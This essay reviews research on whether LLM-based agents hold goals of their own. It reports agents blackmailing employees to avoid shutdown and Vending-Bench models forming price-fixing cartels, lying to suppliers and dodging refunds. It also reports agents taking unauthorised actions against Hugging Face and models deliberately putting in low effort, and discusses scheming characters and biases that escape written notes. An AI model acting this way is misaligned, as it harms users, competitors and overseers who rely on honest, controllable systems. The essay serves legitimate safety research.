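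A second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, produced less inherited drift. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths among the critically ill pressed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than running a portfolio. A low drift score isn't the same as good conduct, since an agent could earn one here by treating insured patients before sicker uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents which hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

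In the pressure version of the fund experiment, each model took over the same GPT-4o mini run ten times, so nobody knows how typical that run was. The goals were also simple opposites, and developers have since released newer models. This kind of takeover is still realistic, because anyone who switches a long session to a stronger model halfway through gives it a history that another agent wrote.

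### Separating low effort from low ability

An agent can keep its goal and still pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

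where $R$ is performance on the task, $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c^*$ does as well as anything with the agent's own abilities could. (This $GD$ is unrelated to the drift score, and here a high value means strong pursuit.)

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that random choices give 15 cm on average. One agent could reach 17.4 cm if it tried, but builds 16.8 cm, so it scores (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. Another agent measures so badly that 16.2 cm is the best it can do. It builds a 16.2 cm tower and scores 1, although its tower is shorter than the first agent's.

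Everitt and colleagues estimate ability by testing the parts of a task separately. For the tower, they first ask the model to estimate the height of one block. A measuring action returns the height with a random error of about 10%, and the model can measure as often as it likes. Averaging 25 readings reduces a typical error of 1 cm to 0.2 cm. The researchers record the size of the errors in the model's estimates, then simulate an agent that makes errors of this size but always picks the two blocks it believes are tallest.

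They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs per task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 11.32 cm for one, though no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but proceeded without taking any more.

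The measure separates effort from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the larger task but still scored very high on the measure, because their mistakes were about what you would expect from their abilities. The researchers found that longer contexts did not explain the shortfall.

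The program around the models was the same, so their differences presumably come from their weights. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and mostly kept that order in a further test where a tower collapsed and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

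Training could have rewarded low effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. On this reading, the agent is balancing the goal in its prompt against others from its training. Simple error explains Gemini 1.5 Pro's run less well, since the model had written down the better course of action. But people often say what they ought to do and then don't do it, and a predictor may have learned that pattern from human text.

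The method assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it only in this toy world, and they excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. They also excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so the results don't cover the kind of model that most agents use now.

The measure also cannot show whether an agent works hard on a task for its own reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success is weaker evidence of alignment in more capable systems, since a system with a different objective may cooperate because doing so serves that objective.

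### The same model in different scaffolds

Developers often test a model by asking it questions, then deploy it inside an agent. This practice assumes that a model's answers about a situation carry over to its behaviour there once a scaffold lets it act, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when run as agents, even without a trick to bypass their safeguards. Kumar and colleagues found similar results for agents that use a web browser.

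These agents are pursuing the user's prompt literally, so their harmful actions don't show that the scaffold made them want to cause harm. Their training is the most likely reason they stopped refusing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that most alignment training compares short replies to short prompts, so a model may learn to refuse in a chat without learning to refuse halfway through a series of tool calls. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

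Training models inside a scaffold would help, but customers can put the same model into scaffolds that its developer never saw. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite large gains in ability, including a scaffold that raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds affect competence, but it doesn't measure what an agent tries to do.

The most careful comparison is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which registered its main design in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop. In another, a second call to the model criticised the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls and combined the results. The questions tested for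 social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals.

On average, the ReAct loop and the critic each changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to come from an error that the scaffold itself introduced. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the model split them up, it usually left out the answer options. The separate calls then answered an open question, and the last call had to match their replies to options they had not seen. Gringras found that even without a scaffold, changing the format from multiple choice to open answers, along with the different scoring this requires, can move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points.

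The averages also obscure cases where the same scaffold affects models in opposite ways. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. The type of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the overall variation in results, but its effects on these two models are large enough to matter a great deal to someone deploying either one.

These experiments tested answers rather than conduct over a long task. The ReAct agent had a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but it called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 cases with a record of its steps. In the other three quarters, the loop stopped after a single call to the model. The small effect of ReAct is good evidence that its prompt and format do little harm on questions like these, but much weaker evidence about an agent that works for hours and changes things as it goes. Gringras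 used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the test software and as a test subject, and asks other researchers to repeat the work with a different model.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) studies conditions closer to real use, in which agents may retrieve information and call tools before they answer. It reports that adding the scaffold to an unchanged model can change its safety behaviour without uniformly reducing its skill at scientific questions. General confusion would probably make both safety and skill worse. The paper concludes that developers should test the assembled agent, and retest it whenever they change the model, the instructions or the tools.

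### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

Unlike these studies, Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study, by Lynch and colleagues, gave agents a reason to protect themselves. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, agents built on models from all the leading providers blackmailed company employees to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of cases, even though the users' requests were harmless. That figure is the highest rate, so typical rates may be much lower.

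Random error is the least convincing explanation for the blackmail. The agent has to recognise damaging information, connect it with the person who can stop the shutdown, and write a threat that uses it. An agent that does this in most runs isn't acting at random, although it may well misjudge its situation.

It is harder to establish whether the agent is pursuing a goal of its own. It can't finish its work once it has been switched off, so it may resist shutdown only to complete the harmless request in the prompt. One could check by telling the agent that its replacement will complete the same task equally well. If it cared only about the task, it would then have no reason to resist, so continued resistance would mean that it had an effective goal nobody wrote down.

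The scenario itself may also prompt the blackmail. A familiar kind of story opens with a threatened machine and an employee with something to hide, and a model that has read many such stories could continue this one without any lasting interest in survival. A staged scenario may let the agent act, but it can still make the decisive facts too obvious, like the questionnaires that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise. If researchers buried the same facts among hundreds of routine emails and the blackmail largely stopped, the role the scenario gives the model would look like the main cause.

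Gringras raises a related worry, which is that researchers who test for scheming assume the test's format doesn't affect the result. That assumption is false for much simpler safety benchmarks, and it isn't safe to take for granted in tests for scheming.

Agents from every leading provider did this, which is evidence against a quirk in one company's training as the cause. Training could still be the cause, because the companies all reward models for finishing tasks despite obstacles, and a model could treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. The models could also be playing a role learned from stories, since the companies train on much the same ones. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. A more informative experiment would be to train the same base model with and without heavy reinforcement learning, then run both versions through the scenario.

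### Price-fixing in a simulated business

Andon Labs, an AI security company, tests how well models run a simulated vending-machine business over a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, according to Futurism, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. In a version called Arena, where several models run competing machines at one location, Claude organised a cartel. Radio Royal reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude congratulated itself on its pricing coordination. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own price for them by 75%. It also saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds.

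The agent was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The instructions gave it the goal of profit but didn't mention forming a cartel as a way to achieve it. Someone who bluffs in a game that rewards bluffing isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere, and the same could be said of a model that treats the exercise as a game. The opposing argument is that a model meant to have its own standards should keep them even when prompted to drop them, and that an instruction like this one is a fair test of whether it does.

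Results from later Claude models suggest that the prompt doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds or used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. The other kinds of behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

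The weights appear to affect behaviour a lot when the goal and scaffold are held fixed. Training is the obvious explanation for the difference between Opus 4.8 and neighbouring models. Ability could also contribute, because a model that is better at spotting profitable schemes will use more of them even if it follows the prompt no more ruthlessly. Opus 4.8 also earned less than earlier models, perhaps because of its restraint. But Andon Labs found that at maximum effort it compacted its context more than twice as often, so forgetting may explain some of the shortfall.

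Claude Opus 5 provides the best evidence against ignorance as an explanation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and later moved towards similar coordination anyway. So it had the relevant knowledge, although its remark may have dropped out of the context by the time it did so. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. These counts are hard to compare because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break, and because each model in Arena faces different opponents, since none competes against itself.

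To help separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, the researchers could rerun the same models with an added instruction to obey competition law and pay valid refunds. If the cartels disappeared, Claude would have been taking "whatever it takes" literally. If they continued or became harder to detect, a drive learned in training would be the more likely cause, at least in a model that had shown it knew the law.

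Events outside simulations raise the same question about motive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating took unauthorised actions against another company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Training on scores could produce such an interest, but so could a prompt that asks for a high score. According to Redwood Research, the agreed scope of the investigation was limited to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

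## Does the whole system inherit the predictor's lack of goals?

If a predictor has no stake in the world, one might hope that an agent built on it has none either. The argument would run like this:

1. A predictor has no goals concerning the world.
2. In an agent loop, the predictor does all the thinking. The rest is ordinary code, which has no goals either.
3. Therefore the agent has no goals concerning the world.

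The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Some properties carry over from parts to wholes, as when a machine with only steel parts is a steel machine, but others depend on how the parts are connected. In an old heating system, a metal strip in the thermostat bends as the temperature changes, which opens or closes the heater's circuit. Neither the strip nor the heater alone keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the two together do. An effective goal is a pattern of response to disturbances, and feedback between parts can produce a response that no part has alone.

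We also can't infer from a system's goals that the predictor inside it shares them. A coding agent may keep working until all the tests pass, but the same network will work to make a test fail if the user requests that. Veedrac's paperclip script is a fictional example of a system pursuing a goal that the model inside it doesn't have.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a system in which one part is a predictor. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. If $Y$ is the reward the critic predicted for the chosen action and $R$ is the reward that followed, the critic's score is $-(R-Y)^2$ and the actor's is $Y$. The critic's only goal is therefore accuracy, and the actor's is to choose actions with high predicted reward, but together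 they pursue actual reward. If the critic of a warehouse robot predicts 8 points for carrying parcels and 2 for standing still, the robot carries parcels. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that nothing in the system was trying to affect the warehouse.

A defender of the argument could reply that these goals belong to the user, who wanted the tests to pass or the parcels moved, and that the machine only carries them out. Where a goal comes from matters when we assign responsibility, but it makes little difference to what the machine does. A guided missile also gets its target from someone else, and it keeps correcting its course without further instructions from that person.

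### Three tests for agency

Whether the whole system counts as an agent depends on the definition. For example, a user might ask a simple coding agent to make all the tests in a project pass. The agent has fixed weights, a file editor, a test runner and no memory between runs.

For Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would choose its actions differently once those actions came to have different effects. Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability

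$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is different, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Researchers can find out what an agent cares about by cutting causal links. If the mouse has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adjusting its behavior to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. In this analysis, the cheese is the mouse's utility, meaning something it values for its own sake.

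We can try the same experiments on the coding agent. If someone secretly swapped the commands for saving and discarding an edit, the agent would probably try the other command once it found that its edit had vanished. Kenton and colleagues argue that a policy produced by reinforcement learning generally fails their definition of an agent once its weights are frozen, so the training process has to be counted as part of the agent. They judge a thermostat the same way, because if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and only its designers would adapt. The coding agent's weights are frozen too, but its observations enter the context and change what it does next, so it seems to pass the test without its training process, at least for changes it can notice.

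Cutting a link also helps to identify the agent's goal. An agent that knows the test runner always reports success will keep repairing the code only if its goal is working code. An analyst who recorded only edits and test reports couldn't distinguish that goal from the goal of getting a good report, because the method can find a goal only among the variables in the model. If the model omits the real goal, the method labels one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

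Unexpectedly, the network and its training process together would count as an agent under their definition, because a different scoring rule in pre-training would produce a different predictor. Like the critic, this agent would aim at accurate predictions. This is compatible with the earlier argument that prediction training rewards no outcome, because the corpus is fixed.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use beliefs and desires instead. They define a language agent as a language model together with files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The surrounding program gives each kind of text its role, for instance by having the model turn observations into beliefs and form plans from beliefs and desires. One can then predict what the agent will do from its beliefs and desires, as one does with a person. They describe Sam, a character in the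 simulated town that Park and colleagues built, who wakes up wanting to run in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes.

In the coding agent, the user's request serves as a desire and the latest test results as beliefs. Somebody who wants the tests to pass and thinks the login test is failing will look at the login code, and so will the agent. If we edit its transcript to say that the payment test failed, it will probably look at the payment code instead. The agent has no separate file of beliefs, so it is at best a borderline case of the design Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have in mind. They also distinguish their design from a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate by itself, and today's coding agents combine features of both.

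Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set a higher standard. An agent's history must shape its actions and goals, it must be able to add to the actions it can take, and it must form new goals of its own. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone and may then start trying to open anything else it finds.

By this standard, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reject Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that searches the web, reads equipment manuals, writes code and runs real chemical experiments. Its set of four modules is fixed, and its memory resets after each experiment. The coding agent fails for the same reasons. It may set itself subgoals during a run, but nothing it has learned shapes the next run. Lasting memory and the ability to write its own tools would bring it much closer to meeting the standard. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the characters in the simulated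 town already fit their model within the simulation.

### What a neutral predictor is good for

Even if the whole system has goals that its predictor lacks, it may still be safer to build agents from neutral parts. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (porby, 2023) calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so any preferences it can be said to have are about which output goes with which input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to come from a dangerous optimiser that resists correction.

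An example shows why the definition needs both conditions. Imagine a machine with a switch. In one position it does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. Taken as a whole, the machine has no unconditional preference, because everything depends on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. A language model's context is also a kind of switch, with a vast number of positions, and porby argues that very few of them produce anything like the second machine. The case for building on predictors is then:

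1. A goal-agnostic predictor does not act on the world by default, so somebody has to prompt it into pursuing something.
2. Very few prompts produce a dangerous agent, and ordinary users have no reason to look for those prompts.
3. A strong predictor is good at working out what people mean, so it can fill the gaps in a vague request.
4. Therefore developers can get useful work from it in small steps and correct their mistakes as they go.

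Chess shows how a predictor differs from an optimiser. A predictor prompted to continue games between superhuman players will beat a human by playing good chess, because that is what such games contain. An optimiser with unlimited computing power that searched for whatever made a loss least likely would also beat a human, but it might find it useful to interfere with its opponent away from the board.

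However, the second premise concerns prompts that people choose more or less innocently, whereas developers search for prompts that work. Suppose one prompt in a million produces a dangerous agent. A company that automatically tries ten million prompts has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one such prompt. If the resulting agent also earns the most money, the company will keep it, even though the predictor stays neutral.

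Porby replied that careless optimisation is usually useless as well as dangerous. A strong optimiser with a badly specified target does something its owner didn't want, and companies should notice this in small failures before large ones occur. A reader countered with the example of a trading firm whose agent discovers insider trading and hides it well. The firm isn't harmed, so it has no reason to complain. Porby accepted that this was possible, though not necessarily easy for the agent. Elsewhere in the discussion, Porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75 to 80% of that risk to misuse.

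In the same comments, porby writes that whatever people build on a goal-agnostic foundation is almost certainly not goal agnostic itself. That would include an agent built on a predictor.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of how a neutral component can serve an optimiser. Some researchers had proposed that a content feed should choose items by the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not by real clicks, so that the feed would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such models to the behaviour of past users, whose opinions did shift in response to what they saw. The model's predictions therefore include the effects of persuasion, and a feed that maximises predicted clicks will use them.

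### Checking whether the predictor is neutral

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, also by porby, distinguishes instrumental behaviour (action taken as a means to a later end) in the predicted text from instrumental behaviour in the model itself. A predictor that continues a story about a burglar will have him disable the alarm. The burglar's action is instrumental, but the model may be giving an undistorted estimate of what comes next. If the model itself had a goal, it would have to distort its predictions somewhere to serve it.

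Porby proposes looking for such distortions. Researchers would cut a large set of documents in half, have the model write new endings, and score how well the real and generated endings serve each of many possible goals. Suppose a machine escapes being switched off in 5% of the real endings and 12% of the generated ones. With enough documents to rule out chance, this would suggest the model leans towards that outcome. Porby admits that nobody can test every possible goal, and that a model that recognised the test could behave well during it.

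In principle, a model that passed would be easier to inspect and to stop. It would have no reason to disguise its internal computations, so a tool that read them could reveal a harmful plan in the text the model was about to produce. It would also have no preference about being switched off, and the scaffold could stop calling it. A character in the text might object, but the objection would be only text unless the scaffold had given the agent some control over its own process.

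Current models depart from this ideal. Porby notes that fine-tuning made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate on a standard test, and Claude's strong preference for heads in the coin experiment closely resembles the kind of distortion the test would check for. To keep training on prediction, porby suggests labelling texts by quality and letting users condition on the labels. A model that has learned separate labels for niceness and correctness could be set high on niceness and low on correctness, and in porby's example it then cheerfully explains that dolphins have opposable thumbs hidden inside their flippers. The labels specify what kind of text to predict, so training never has to push the model towards the highest possible score.

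This would keep the training objective close to prediction, but porby acknowledges a serious gap where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, as with the bank forecasts.

### Goals that people can read

A different argument for language agents relies on the scaffold. Herd argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that people could set these agents' goals in English and check much of their thinking, which is in English too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the idea:

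1. A language agent's goal is a sentence in ordinary language, and its program makes that sentence guide its plans.
2. Language models understand such sentences well enough to know what people mean.
3. People can read the goal and the plans, and can stop an agent whose plans look dangerous.
4. Therefore these agents are much easier to align than agents trained only on rewards.

They contrast such agents with older ones that learned unintended behavior. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. In a racing game that gave points for hitting targets, a boat went in circles hitting the same ones. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. A language model told to stack the bricks or win the race already has the information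 to distinguish these tricks from the intended task.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this could matter with Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of the risk from AI that seeks power. Carlsmith's probabilities for four steps towards catastrophe, given that developers build human-level AI, multiply to

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.1$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and the second by two, which gives about 0.0005. With milder reductions, they get about 0.019. The first result is 200 times smaller than Carlsmith's because the three divisors multiply to 200. The reductions are their own judgement, so these calculations add no new evidence.

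The main objection is that the agent might not actually pursue its written goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent built on a future model, GPT-10, which has developed its own goals. If the agent were told to organise a party, the model could write a plan that secretly serves those goals instead. They consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent or how that agent works. The model's weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

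A commenter replied that training on human feedback already scores models on fairly long tasks, and that developers would train some models specifically as agents. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model serving huge numbers of users would still have to work out that a given prompt came from an agent, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and hide the plan somewhere the model could find it again.

That answer was stronger for the agents of 2023 than for today's. A coding agent's prompt now lists its tools, its permissions and often the purpose of the whole system, so the model doesn't have to guess that it is controlling an agent. Some scaffolds also carry the model's internal reasoning from one call to the next in a form the user may never see.

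A model doesn't need to store a plan if its weights produce the same bias in every call. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally good suppliers 200 times, and its weights make it pick the first supplier 55% of the time. It will choose that supplier about 110 times instead of 100, which is within the range of ordinary chance. Its notes won't show the bias because there is no plan to write down. But over a hundred such runs the expected excess is 1,000 purchases, about fourteen times the standard deviation, so an auditor who compared many runs would find the bias.

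Written reasoning can also omit what drives a decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a hint in the prompt influenced a model's answer, but the model's stated reasons did not mention the hint. They reply that a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent reads web pages, emails and its own earlier output, any of which can contain a hint. In the investment-fund experiments, some agents bought shares that served the opposite of their assigned goal, even though that goal was still in the system prompt.

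They also suggest having a separate model grade every plan, or having ten copies of the model each propose a plan and letting the agent act only if all ten agree. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of proposing the same bad plan, all ten would propose it once in ten billion cases. But copies with the same weights and prompt are likely to make the same mistake, so the real figure could be close to 10%. A grader from a different developer would probably add more protection than nine extra copies.

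Herd later judged that useful agents had to wait for specialised training in reasoning, which also weakens the argument. If agents' skill comes from that training, the goals they act on may partly come from it too, and those goals are in the weights, where nobody can read them directly. The written goal is still useful because it gives people a standard for judging an agent's behaviour.

### Dangerous characters

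Critics of the simulator view think that even if the network is neutral and only a character in its text has goals, this would help very little. A capable enough character could treat the network as part of its environment. It could behave well so that the network keeps simulating it, while using its outputs to gain influence in the outside world. On this view, the simulator account has moved the problem from the boundary between the model and the world to the boundary between the character and the model.

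The best reply is that a scheming character depends on the predictor that writes it. The predictor continues the scheming only while that is the likely next event, and it will also write the mistakes and setbacks that schemers suffer in its training text. The character cannot plan better than the text makes probable. To succeed, it also has to know that a model is simulating it, which most characters in human writing have no reason to suspect. The separation between character and predictor may therefore make a successful scheme less likely.

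An agent loop removes much of this protection. The character can read in the prompt that it is an AI system and what its actions really did, and the prompt brings it back on every call. A commenter under *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argued that a character's preferences should have little effect on a model's predictions overall, as long as nobody prompts the model to play one character for a whole task. Most agents do prompt the model this way. The commenter still expected predictors to make agents easier to align, and thought people would turn them into agents anyway because agents get more done without supervision.

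So the objection is strongest for long-running agents with real tools. It shows that a harmful character can do harm once its actions affect the world, even if the network itself is neutral. It doesn't show that harmful characters are common, and post-training has a large influence on which character appears.

### Predicting the wrong author

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, takes a middle position. It argues that carefully conditioning predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models, but warns that this could fail badly because a model may predict another AI system's output without the user realising it.

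An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks a predictor to continue a document that begins as an important research paper. Before accounting for the paper's quality, the predictor assigns a 99% probability to a human author and 1% to an advanced AI.

| Quality the user asks for | Share of human papers that good | Share of AI papers that good | Probability that the author is an AI |
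|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Revolutionary | 0.01% | 10% | 91% |

The more impressive the work, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of about 90% that an AI wrote a given revolutionary paper, and a 50% probability that such an AI is misaligned. Then about 45% of the revolutionary papers it generates will be predictions of what a misaligned AI would write, and some of these could contain subtle sabotage. The predictor has no harmful aim and makes no error, so a test for distorted predictions would find nothing wrong.

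The remedy is to choose conditions that make a trustworthy human the most probable author. A user can describe a situation in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist and ask for work that a talented person might have produced. This limits the method, because a request far beyond human ability has no plausible human author. The method also becomes harder to apply as AI systems write more of the internet, which makes an AI author more probable from the start.

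This strategy is harder to apply to agents. Their prompts usually state that the writer is an AI, so the predictor only has to infer what kind of AI the writer is. A base model would have to rely on its training corpus, which includes many stories about machines that turn against their makers. Post-training provides better evidence by showing the model thousands of examples of a helpful assistant. But the model is then no longer the plain predictor whose safety Hubinger and colleagues set out to analyse, and one has to check what else the training taught it.

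### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

If two people would expect a system to behave the same way under every disturbance they can think of, they disagree only about a word. Some of these disputes are of this kind. Kenton and colleagues' definition seems to admit the simple coding agent, while van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's excludes it, but followers of both would expect the agent to make the same edit after the same failed test. The same is true of much of the argument over whether a goal belongs to the network, the character or the whole system.

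Whether we call the system an agent can still have consequences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a strict threshold for the term partly because people trust agents in ways that they don't trust machines, and because it might be wrong to treat a real artificial agent as a mere tool. These reasons concern how people should treat the system, and the label doesn't change which command it will run next.

Other disagreements lead to different predictions, so experiments could help to settle them.

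| Experiment | If the scaffold and prompt supply the goals | If the weights supply some too |
|---|---|---|
| Give one model many unrelated goals in the same scaffold | Side effects differ from goal to goal | The same side effect keeps appearing |
| Tell an agent that a different model will finish its task equally well | It hands over | It delays, or tries to stay involved |
| Let an agent leave notes for later runs on other tasks | The notes contain useful facts | The notes protect its access or promote an old aim |
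| Have the model continue texts that have nothing to do with assistants | Its errors lean in no particular direction | The endings favour certain outcomes |

No single row would be decisive. A recurring side effect could come from a habit that serves no goal, such as reformatting every file the agent opens. To tell a habit from a goal, an experimenter would have to block the agent's usual way of producing the effect and see whether it found another. A role learned from fiction could also make an agent persist in its task, as in the blackmail scenario.

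Porby and the critics both accept that people can turn a neutral predictor into a dangerous agent. They disagree partly about how often people will do it, and whether early failures will be visible and damaging enough to stop them. That depends on competition, liability and who has access to the models, which no test of a predictor can measure.
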